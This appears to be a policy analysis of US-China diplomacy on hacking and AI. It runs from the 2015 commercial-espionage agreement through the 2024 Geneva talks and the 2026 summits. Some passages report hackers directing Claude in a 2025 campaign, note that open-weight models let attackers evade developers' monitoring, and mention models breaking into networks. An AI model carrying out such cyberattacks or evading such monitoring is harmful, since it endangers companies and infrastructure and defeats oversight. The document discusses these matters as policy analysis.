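First, FireEye counted break-ins of every kind, including apparent military espionage and break-ins at government agencies, while the agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage. The total could have fallen because China did less of the spying it was still free to do, or commercial theft could have continued even as the total fell sharply.

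Second, companies often discover intruders months or years late. The blogger at emptywheel pointed out that the recent numbers might rise as more victims called FireEye in about old break-ins. One group in FireEye's study first entered an American software company's network in December 2012 and was back in early 2016. Late discovery would make the chart undercount break-ins in its last few months. It explains the whole decline less convincingly, because by June 2016 victims had had up to two years to notice break-ins from the second half of 2014.

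Chinese groups kept hacking foreign companies after the agreement. FireEye described ten cases from late 2015 to mid-2016 in which they broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including an American aerospace manufacturer and several semiconductor firms. The intruders stole passwords, left hidden ways back in and packaged files, but FireEye didn't report seeing business files leave the network in any of the ten cases during that period. The cases are suspicious but not clear violations, because the agreement forbids theft to benefit companies and doesn't cover break-ins alone.

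There is some reason to trust the overall picture. FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers and had no obvious commercial reason to report a decline in their attacks. American intelligence officials largely agreed with its conclusions (Sanger, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, 2016). Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). A senior administration official was more cautious, saying that the government was "still doing an assessment" (NDTV).

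### The accusations of 2018

American complaints resumed under Trump. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In March 2018 Trump said in a presidential memorandum that China "conducts and supports" theft from the networks of American companies (Federal Register, 2018). The memorandum, which also ordered work on tariffs, drew on an investigation by the US Trade Representative, whose office claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement. That November the Trade Representative said the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, FreightWaves reported.

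A trade office that wants tariffs has an interest in finding violations, so its claims are not enough on their own. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, is a better source. He said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year (Bloomberg). He also said that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was not black and white (Reuters).

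The most detailed accusation came that December, when American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Tianjin branch of the Ministry of State Security. The men allegedly belonged to APT10, a group that had stolen business information for more than a decade and was still doing so in 2018 (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*). One of its methods was to break into companies that manage computer systems for others, then use their passwords to enter the clients' networks. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said he suspected that this violated the 2015 promise, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If the allegations are true, at least one group with ties to the state never stopped stealing business information.

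### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began more than a year before the presidents announced the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. But it might have kept the numbers low afterwards. Joyce's remarks fit that reading, since he described a large drop since 2015 even while accusing China of cheating. His evidence is partly independent of FireEye's, because the NSA doesn't have to wait for victims to notice a break-in. But FireEye found no sign of the coordinated change in behaviour that one might expect if Xi had ordered all the Chinese groups to stop. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016.

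The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline. Obama didn't create the power to impose them until April 2015, and the threat became specific only that August. The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 fits the timing much better, since it came just before the decline began. FireEye thought that such measures might have led Beijing to reconsider, and its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, included the sanctions threat among several causes. The threat does seem to best explain why China signed. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, and Meng's trip to Washington followed within two weeks of the first reports.

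Xi also reorganised China's military to bring scattered hacking units under central control and stop officers from using state resources for private business. He launched his anti-corruption campaign soon after taking power in late 2012 and took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014. At the end of 2015 he created the Strategic Support Force, which combined the army's space, cyber and electronic warfare units. An officer who had been stealing designs for a friendly manufacturer would have had good reason to stop well before the new force existed.

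Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may also have planned to move espionage from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Break-ins would fall while the new teams set up, and later ones would be harder to detect. In that case, China gave up very little in 2015 and got a successful state visit. The APT10 charges, which concern the ministry and not the army, fit this account. But if Chinese hackers had only become harder to detect, the NSA should have seen a smaller drop than private companies did, and Joyce still called the drop dramatic.

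Most likely, the reorganisation and the exposure of Chinese hacking in 2013 and 2014 started the decline in hacking, the threat of sanctions produced the agreement, and the agreement helped keep hacking down for about two years. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years. Nobody can say how much hacking there would have been without the agreement.

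### What made the agreement possible

China and the United States could agree because the deal prohibited so little. The United States said it didn't steal trade secrets for its companies, China officially denied doing so, and both could keep spying on each other's governments.

China also risked sanctions if it refused. The threat was credible because the legal power to impose them already existed, officials had drafted the measures, and Xi's visit set a deadline. Such a threat works only while the other side can avoid the penalty by complying. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and restricting Chinese investment for many reasons besides hacking. Segal and Laskai think Chinese officials may have concluded they had little left to gain by keeping the promise.

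Finally, people outside government could see some of the results. The victims were mostly companies, which hired firms such as FireEye to investigate, and those firms could publish totals without revealing any intelligence agency's sources. They could count break-ins but rarely prove what the stolen data was for, so the dispute over compliance was never clearly resolved. AI developers can now observe some hacking too. When Anthropic caught hackers using Claude in 2025, it could read the instructions they gave the model, which is closer to evidence of intent than anything FireEye had. But hackers can avoid this monitoring by downloading an open-weight model.

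## What official talks on AI did the two governments hold before 2026?

The US and Chinese governments held only one official meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it six months earlier in California. Six months after the meeting, in Lima, they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima they also argued about hacking, but neither government connected that argument with AI in its account.

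### The agreement to talk

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. China had already shown that it would sign a text on AI safety. Two weeks earlier, the Chinese and US governments had joined 26 others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier models. Camp and Bachman, two analysts at a US government laboratory, recount the signing in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

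According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold talks, but lists them under "dialogue and cooperation" and doesn't mention risk. According to the same document, Xi complained that American export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

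Both readouts record the plan, so talks on AI reached level four, but neither mentions hacking. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the plan "a modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. In *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), Biden said only that experts would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues".

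### What each side wanted in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation in Geneva. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed a defence ministry or an intelligence service among its participants. Agencies linked to hacking were therefore less directly involved than in the cybercrime talks that followed the 2015 agreement, which China's Ministry of State Security attended.

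American officials told reporters before the talks that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and state their concerns directly, without aiming for any particular result. They also ruled out joint research and said that US technology controls were "not up for negotiation" (Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). The Chinese delegation proposed joint research projects and tried to reverse the limits on technology sales, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

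Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so this may be largely the American side's recollection. It is consistent with the Chinese readout, which includes a protest about the restrictions.

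American officials disagree about why the Chinese side reacted this way. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, thinks that Chinese leaders cared more about using AI in their economy than about building a system that matches the full range of human abilities, so loss of control seemed remote to them. He also thinks they suspect any American proposal to limit a capability of "being a trap". Remler doubts that China was uninterested in the most advanced AI or unaware of its risks. He thinks Chinese laboratories were behind because they lacked computing power. If he is right, the delegation showed indifference partly to bargain for relief from export controls. Singer, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), says that in 2024 the United States rejected any such trade of "chips for safety".

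Singer blames the poor result on a mismatch between the technical experts the Americans brought and the foreign policy specialists the Chinese brought. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American team differently, saying that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel. The published lists name ministries and only a few people, so they don't show which account is right.

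### What the two governments reported

The two governments did not issue a joint statement. On 15 May the White House published its account, the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Yang's department posted its own on the social network WeChat. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese text.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
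| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Agree a global framework and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
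| Cyber operations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Each government reported only its own complaint. They also disagreed about who should write international rules. China has long wanted the United Nations to do so, which would give developing countries more say and make it harder for Washington to set the standards with its allies. The United States was doing much of its work through the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. It also used the United Nations, where China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and the United States backed a Chinese one that July.

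The American phrase about misuse is the closest either account comes to mentioning hacking. Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant, as Keaten and Chan noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The phrase could cover AI-enabled hacking, but also surveillance of Chinese citizens, faked videos or military uses. The advance briefings were equally vague. One official expected to cover "the full range of risks" but would not prejudge specifics (BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks*, 2024), and officials declined to answer questions about particular risks, The Washington Times (2024) reported. AI-enabled hacking doesn't reach even level one for Geneva, because officials did not say in these briefings that anyone planned to raise it.

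Someone may have raised hacking anyway, but the participants' later accounts are about runaway AI and export controls. When asked to look ahead three weeks after the meeting, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, gave the example of an exchange on aligning advanced AI with human values. Given his job, he would probably have mentioned hacking if it had been a large part of the talks. The omission isn't surprising, since the meeting took place in May 2024, almost a year before any model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises.

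### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need for people to keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has almost the same sentence, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) from The Public's Radio.

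The statement is at level four, just short of level five, because the leaders affirmed a need but neither promised to do or refrain from anything. It is also narrower than many later descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the text covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still sort the radar data that warns of an attack, or recommend a response to the president. The text also doesn't forbid either country from using AI to break into the computers that the other's nuclear forces depend on, which might be the most dangerous AI-enabled cyber operation.

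Several things made agreement on the sentence possible. The United States had already made the same commitment in a 2022 joint document with Britain and France, so Biden gave up nothing new. American officials had been publicly urging China and Russia to match it, and they hoped for an early result from Geneva. China could agree without slowing the growth of its arsenal. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024) gives estimates of about 500 warheads for China at the time and 3,708 for the United States. Neither government had to open a site to inspectors or accept a limit on its AI models. It's also hard to imagine a president of either country wanting to hand this decision to a machine.

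The leaders added a looser sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The phrase looks Chinese, since Chinese delegates had called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" at a 2023 conference on military AI. China later declined to sign an American declaration with more detailed principles on the subject. The main Chinese readout from Lima omits both the sentence on military AI and the need to address AI risks. Both appear in a fuller summary that the foreign ministry's spokesperson issued a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

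Biden and Xi also discussed hacking that day, as a separate subject from AI. Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure, and Xi answered that there was no evidence for this "irrational claim" and that China was itself a target. Both governments reported the exchange, so it almost certainly happened, but it stays at level three because they recorded no shared outcome. The presidents could agree on a sentence about AI because it contained no accusation, while any sentence about hacking would have had to start from one that Xi rejected.

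### Why there was no second round

Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed AI in Beijing in August 2024. According to a Xinhua report in China Daily, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk, and nobody announced a date.

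Scholars at Fudan University write in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) that the second round did not go ahead as planned after Trump returned to office. Good evidence supports this. Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not very interested. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse the technology. By that April, Camp and Bachman had found no sign of whether the administration meant to resume the talks. The Asia Society says Center's post at the State Department did not continue under the new administration.

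But Biden's team also didn't hold a second round in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. Sullivan believes Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans. With an election coming in November, Chinese officials also had an obvious reason to wait to see who their counterparts would be.

Trump and Xi held the next presidential meeting in Busan on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the result as a trade deal and leads with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies. The Chinese account lists AI, along with measures against money laundering, among the areas in which the two sides would expand exchanges (MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus*, 2025). That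 puts AI at level three, because it is named as a field for cooperation with no stated risk or date for talks. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the Claude hacking campaign when the presidents met.

### Unofficial talks among experts

Between official meetings, scientists, retired officers and former officials kept talking. Diplomats call these talks Track 2 when no serving officials take part and Track 1.5 when some do. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight such US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024, two of them specifically on the safety of frontier models. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for more than five years, which has produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

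Another group met in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, took part and described the work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The participants had spent years on definitions of autonomous weapons and on how to test military AI. In one exercise, an invented country's weapon killed another's pilot because its algorithm had failed. The players found that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The group then began drafting rules for investigating such incidents. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by mistake would create the same problem, but the group worked on weapons and planned to take up chemical and biological threats next.

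The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, did take up hacking. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was the ability to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. By late 2026, models that could break into a simulated company network unaided had arguably reached that line. The proposal covered what AI systems can do on their own, so it wouldn't stop a government from using AI in operations that its officers direct.

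It is unclear how much these unofficial talks influenced the two governments. A former senior US official who took part in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 summit without Track 2 talks, which made officials comfortable enough to put such a complicated subject before their leaders. Such influence is plausible, since former officials brief their old colleagues, and the American participants met Pentagon staff before they went to Thailand. But the official was anonymous and was judging his own work. Biden gave a simpler reason at Woodside for discussing AI, saying that almost every major leader he met wanted to talk about it. There is even less evidence that the Beijing red lines had any influence, since neither government's account of the Geneva talks two months later contained anything like them.

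### Foundation or procedure?

Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two governments could do something about AI together. In the RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani similarly argued that the Geneva meeting set a useful precedent simply by taking place when relations were so tense. By contrast, the Fudan scholars report that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, regards US-China technology dialogues as mostly process with little substance.

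The criticism of the Geneva talks is fair, and perhaps too mild. A process would have included regular meetings, named counterparts and a list of tasks, as the cybercrime dialogue did for a while after 2015, but the AI talks had one session and no follow-up. Lima is better evidence for Sullivan's view, because the two governments agreed on matching language about a specific danger. The Lima agreement shows that they can agree on AI when the commitment is short, requires neither to give anything up and needs no verification. Limits on AI-enabled hacking would fail to meet at least the last two conditions.

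When Claude Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026, they discussed AI mainly through their trade negotiators because the channel that Chhabra, Center and Yang had opened no longer existed.

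## Was AI-enabled hacking discussed in Beijing in May 2026?

Trump says he and Xi discussed hacking at their Beijing meeting, and both governments say the two men discussed AI. No participant has clearly said they discussed AI-enabled hacking. Officials had considered that subject beforehand, but mainly as something criminals and terrorists might do.

### What officials said beforehand

A week before Trump arrived, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead for the United States. According to scholars at Fudan University, the newspaper named three risks that the talks might cover: frontier models that fail unexpectedly or escape control, autonomous weapons that act in unintended ways, and large-scale attacks by terrorists or cybercrime gangs using open-weight models. The third would include AI-enabled hacking by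 private groups but not hacking by either government, such as the campaign that Anthropic had blamed on a Chinese state group six months earlier.

On 13 May, the day Trump landed, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that two US officials had said he would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi, though they thought substantive commitments unlikely. White House officials acknowledged that models such as Mythos had made it essential to have a "channel of communication" with China to avoid conflicts over the models' use. Chatham House expected officials to seek such a channel but not to address the underlying competition.

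A source told Chen that China had proposed a formal mechanism for AI talks, led by Bessent and Liao Min, the vice finance minister. In Geneva, by American accounts, the Chinese delegation had treated the dangers of advanced AI as academic. Much of the change was probably due to Mythos, which Chinese organisations could not use.

Chen noted that neither finance ministry specialises in AI. The Fudan scholars thought choosing them was practical but expected it to pull the talks towards export controls. Finance ministries do know a good deal about protecting banks, which is relevant because, as Singer pointed out, Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. But the ministries have no say over what the National Security Agency or China's Ministry of State Security does, so the proposed format was much better suited to discussing criminals than the two governments'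 own hackers.

These reports put AI-enabled hacking at level one before the summit.

### What the two governments wrote down

The White House issued a short readout on 14 May, which Fox News (2026) quoted at length. On 17 May the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a readout for each day: *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026). Late on the second day it added a long *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

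| Subject | American accounts, 14 and 17 May | Chinese accounts, 14 and 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion a year in farm goods | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes", including tariff cuts on both sides |
| New bodies | Boards of trade and investment | The same two boards |
| Iran | No nuclear weapon; no tolls in the Strait of Hormuz | Negotiation; reopen the strait while the ceasefire holds |
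| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue in the relationship |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chip export controls | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hacking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The White House addressed its fact sheet to American workers, farmers and industry, so the absence of AI from it is weak evidence that the talks left the subject out. The Chinese omission is more surprising, because after Busan China had named AI among the areas in which the two sides would expand exchanges. In Beijing, Wang listed eight fields for more contact, including tourism and agriculture but not AI. Law enforcement, which was on the list, could cover cybercrime, since the two governments had discussed hacking under that heading in 2017, but Wang didn't say so.

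China then changed its account. On 15 May a Japanese broadcaster asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, whether the talks had produced anything on AI. He replied only that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). Three days later he responded to the White House fact sheet with another list of fields for dialogue, which again left out AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026).

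On 19 May China Central Television asked about AI, and this time Guo answered. He said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch talks between the governments, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). The question came from a state broadcaster, so the ministry had probably decided by then to announce the talks. Guo did not explain the delay or mention hacking.

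Bessent had already said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he also called the AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. Guo's announcement confirmed the plan Bessent had described, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* noted.

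But Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had seen no similar written statement from the US government when they wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* the following week. The White House later included the AI dialogue in its fact sheet on the September summit.

The two governments may have had different talks in mind. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from private groups, which would burden China, whose leading models anyone can download. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but didn't name a risk. Two Chinese scholars, neither speaking for the government, were more specific. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted the talks to cover cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned that a government could mistake an AI malfunction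 for a deliberate attack.

Export controls had dominated the Chinese side's complaints in Geneva but seem to have played little part in Beijing. Greer had ruled them out as a topic in an April interview for Semafor's *Greer*. After the first day, he said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026)). MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own chips, which made it less anxious for relief.

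Trump contradicted both Greer and himself. When a reporter asked about the H200, Nvidia's advanced AI chip, Trump said that it "didn't come up" and, a few sentences later, that "it did come up". He and Greer could both be right if the chip came up outside Thursday's formal meeting, which was the one Greer was describing. Greer's interview appeared shortly after eight on Friday morning in Beijing, before a private meeting later that day, and by Wang's count the presidents spent nearly nine hours together. Reuters reported that Greer also told Bloomberg that 15 to 17 American chief executives had spoken on Thursday about their companies' issues. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was travelling with the delegation.

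### What Trump said about hacking

The only direct evidence that the presidents discussed hacking comes from Trump's conversation with reporters on the flight home on 15 May. Senate Democrats posted the fullest version, a transcript titled *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026). In it, Trump talks about AI and hacking at different times, in answer to different questions.

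AI came up first, just after the question about chips. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he said, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump answered, "Could be, yeah. Could be." The reporter then asked whether the presidents had specifically discussed those risks. The transcript runs the reply together with the question, but Trump seems to have said that they discussed almost everything except reducing tariffs. The next question was about Iran.

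Later, after a long exchange on Taiwan, a reporter asked whether Trump had raised China's cyberattacks in the United States with Xi, and began to ask about the Ministry of State Security. "I did," Trump said. He said Xi had "talked about attacks that we did in China", and added, "You know, what they do, we do too." He compared the attacks to spying, which he said both countries did.

The reporter asked whether Trump meant spying or infrastructure. Trump said he meant spying, and that he had answered a similar question the day before with "we spy like hell on them, too". The reporter then asked about code that China was placing in American infrastructure for possible use in a conflict, a practice known as pre-positioning that US officials attribute to the group Volt Typhoon. "Well, you don't know that," Trump said. He wanted to see the evidence but thought it "very possible". He said he had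 told the Chinese, "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", and that the United States probably did know what China was doing. He called it all a double-edged sword.

Trump did not volunteer any of this. Neither he nor Bret Baier mentioned hacking in a long television interview in Beijing that morning, *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News, 5.15.26* (2026). On AI, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about guardrails but that these were hard to agree on because "we are competing". He also said they had discussed how far ahead the United States was.

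His answer about hacking still deserves some trust, even though he said yes to nearly every subject that reporters named on the plane and may simply have been agreeing. The Chinese readout confirms that the presidents discussed at least two of those subjects, Ukraine and the Korean peninsula. He also said, unprompted, that Xi had complained about American attacks. Xi made a similar point to Biden in Lima, when he said that China was itself a target.

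The discussion was probably short. In *Trump On China's Spying on the US* (2026), Stein concluded from the same remarks that Trump and Xi exchanged slight complaints and moved on. Nextgov asked the White House and the Chinese embassy for comment for its article *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026), but neither commented immediately.

### A concession or an opening?

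Williams and Badgi read Trump's remarks as a surprising concession. They think Xi turned the conversation from Chinese hacking to American hacking, and that Trump then accepted that the two were equivalent. American intelligence agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States, and the Trump administration had already shelved sanctions over the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Chinese officials can now quote Trump when American diplomats complain about Chinese hacking.

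The remark about spying probably did little harm, since the Americans had already treated such espionage as normal in 2015. Trump's remark about infrastructure is harder to defend. The US complaint about Volt Typhoon depends on the difference between collecting secrets and preparing to cut off a city's water, and on evidence that the intruders are doing the latter. Trump questioned that evidence and then suggested that the United States does comparable things.

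The exchange could also be seen as a useful admission. Two governments cannot easily negotiate limits on something that both deny doing. In 2015 they avoided this problem by promising to refrain from a kind of theft that neither admitted to. But a government would have to admit to having hidden access to power grids before it could offer to remove it. If both presidents privately accept that their countries have such access, their officials could at least discuss which targets to leave alone.

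That reading holds only if Xi admitted something too. Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) suggests that he tacitly did, confirming what lower-ranking Chinese officials routinely deny. But in Trump's account, Xi only accused the United States, which Chinese officials regularly do in public. Only Trump admitted anything, and he didn't mention asking for anything in return. On this evidence, his remarks look more like a concession than an opening offer, though American negotiators could still have tried to use them later.

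### How far each subject got

Hacking reached level two in Beijing because one participant said it came up, but neither government recorded it in writing. It ranked higher in Lima, where both governments recorded Biden's complaint and Xi's reply. AI reached level three on 19 May, when China announced the dialogue. It nearly reached level four because Bessent had said much the same thing in spoken remarks.

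AI-enabled hacking stayed at level one. Trump's "Could be" came closest to level two, but he was answering a question about what guardrails might cover, not about what he had said to Xi. Bessent's protocol must have been partly about hacking, given how much Mythos had alarmed banks, but he was describing future talks, and only about private groups. When Trump spoke about the two governments hacking each other, he didn't mention AI. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody raised the possibility that either government would use AI to hack the other.

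News reports and analyses differed widely on how much AI featured at the summit, largely because of when they were written. Before the talks, Davies wrote in *Trump in China* that AI-enabled warfare and cybersecurity were "set to dominate", relying mainly on the expectations of one researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The official documents available between 14 and 18 May did not mention AI. From 19 May there was an agreement for journalists to report, but most had left Beijing by then. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander still thought the AI dialogue had received too little attention.

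The disagreement is also partly about what counts as AI. People who follow the chip trade thought a summit that left out export controls had barely addressed AI. Williams and Badgi, who had expected AI and chips to be a priority, found that the presidents had discussed very little beyond shared safety standards. But people who follow AI safety saw the agreement to resume official talks after two years as the main news.

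## What did the September and November 2026 meetings do about AI-directed cyberattacks?

American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks when Xi came to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but their published wording on both does not mention cyberattacks. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced an understanding that people must be involved in major military actions. Neither government has written it down, and it would rule out very few cyber operations.

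### What Washington planned to raise

When Trump left Beijing in May, Bessent thought talks on AI could start within four to eight weeks, but they did not start for four months. On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Reuters reported that five people who knew of the plans expected the talks in September, before Xi's visit. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the story, lists attacks on critical infrastructure, stronger military capabilities and disrupted labour markets among the dangers the two governments were weighing. Four of the sources said Bessent would lead for the United States, but officials had not settled the agenda, the place or the other participants.

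Both governments worried about hacking, but for different reasons. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities included Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. China therefore seemed most concerned about who would have the strongest hacking tools. Its officials were also considering limiting foreign access to China's best models, which would be a large change for its open-weight developers. One source said China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected a first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

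Bessent sounded less conciliatory. When Fox Business Network asked him about the talks that day, he did not directly confirm them and complained that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones. He was apparently referring to distillation, or training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

The American plan became more specific in early September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Two days after Reuters first ran that story, Nikkei Asia reported that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was first on the American list, and that Beijing hoped to use the summit to reopen discussion of the controls on advanced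 chips. Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, compared the two reports and warned that both relied on anonymous sources and neither agenda was final.

The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" suggests operations that an AI agent largely runs by itself. Taken literally, it would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the 2025 campaign in which Claude did most of the work, but not a human hacker's use of a model to help write a deceptive email. The word "attacks" might also exclude espionage.

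Under the proposal for laboratories, if Anthropic noticed someone using Claude to probe power companies, it might block the accounts and send a description of the user's methods to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could then look for the same behaviour among their own customers. The proposal suited a negotiation led by a finance minister, because companies would do the work and neither government would have to promise anything about its own hackers.

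It also had two obvious weaknesses. Moonshot can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Kimi K3. If Anthropic warned a Chinese company about another campaign like the one it had blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, the attackers might soon learn of the warning.

Reuters also expected a separate AI safety dialogue in mid-September, which would have been the first official US-China talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. A White House official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", and both accounts turned out to be partly right.

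### The New York talks

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang on 20 September, four days before Xi went to the White House. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. He described the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

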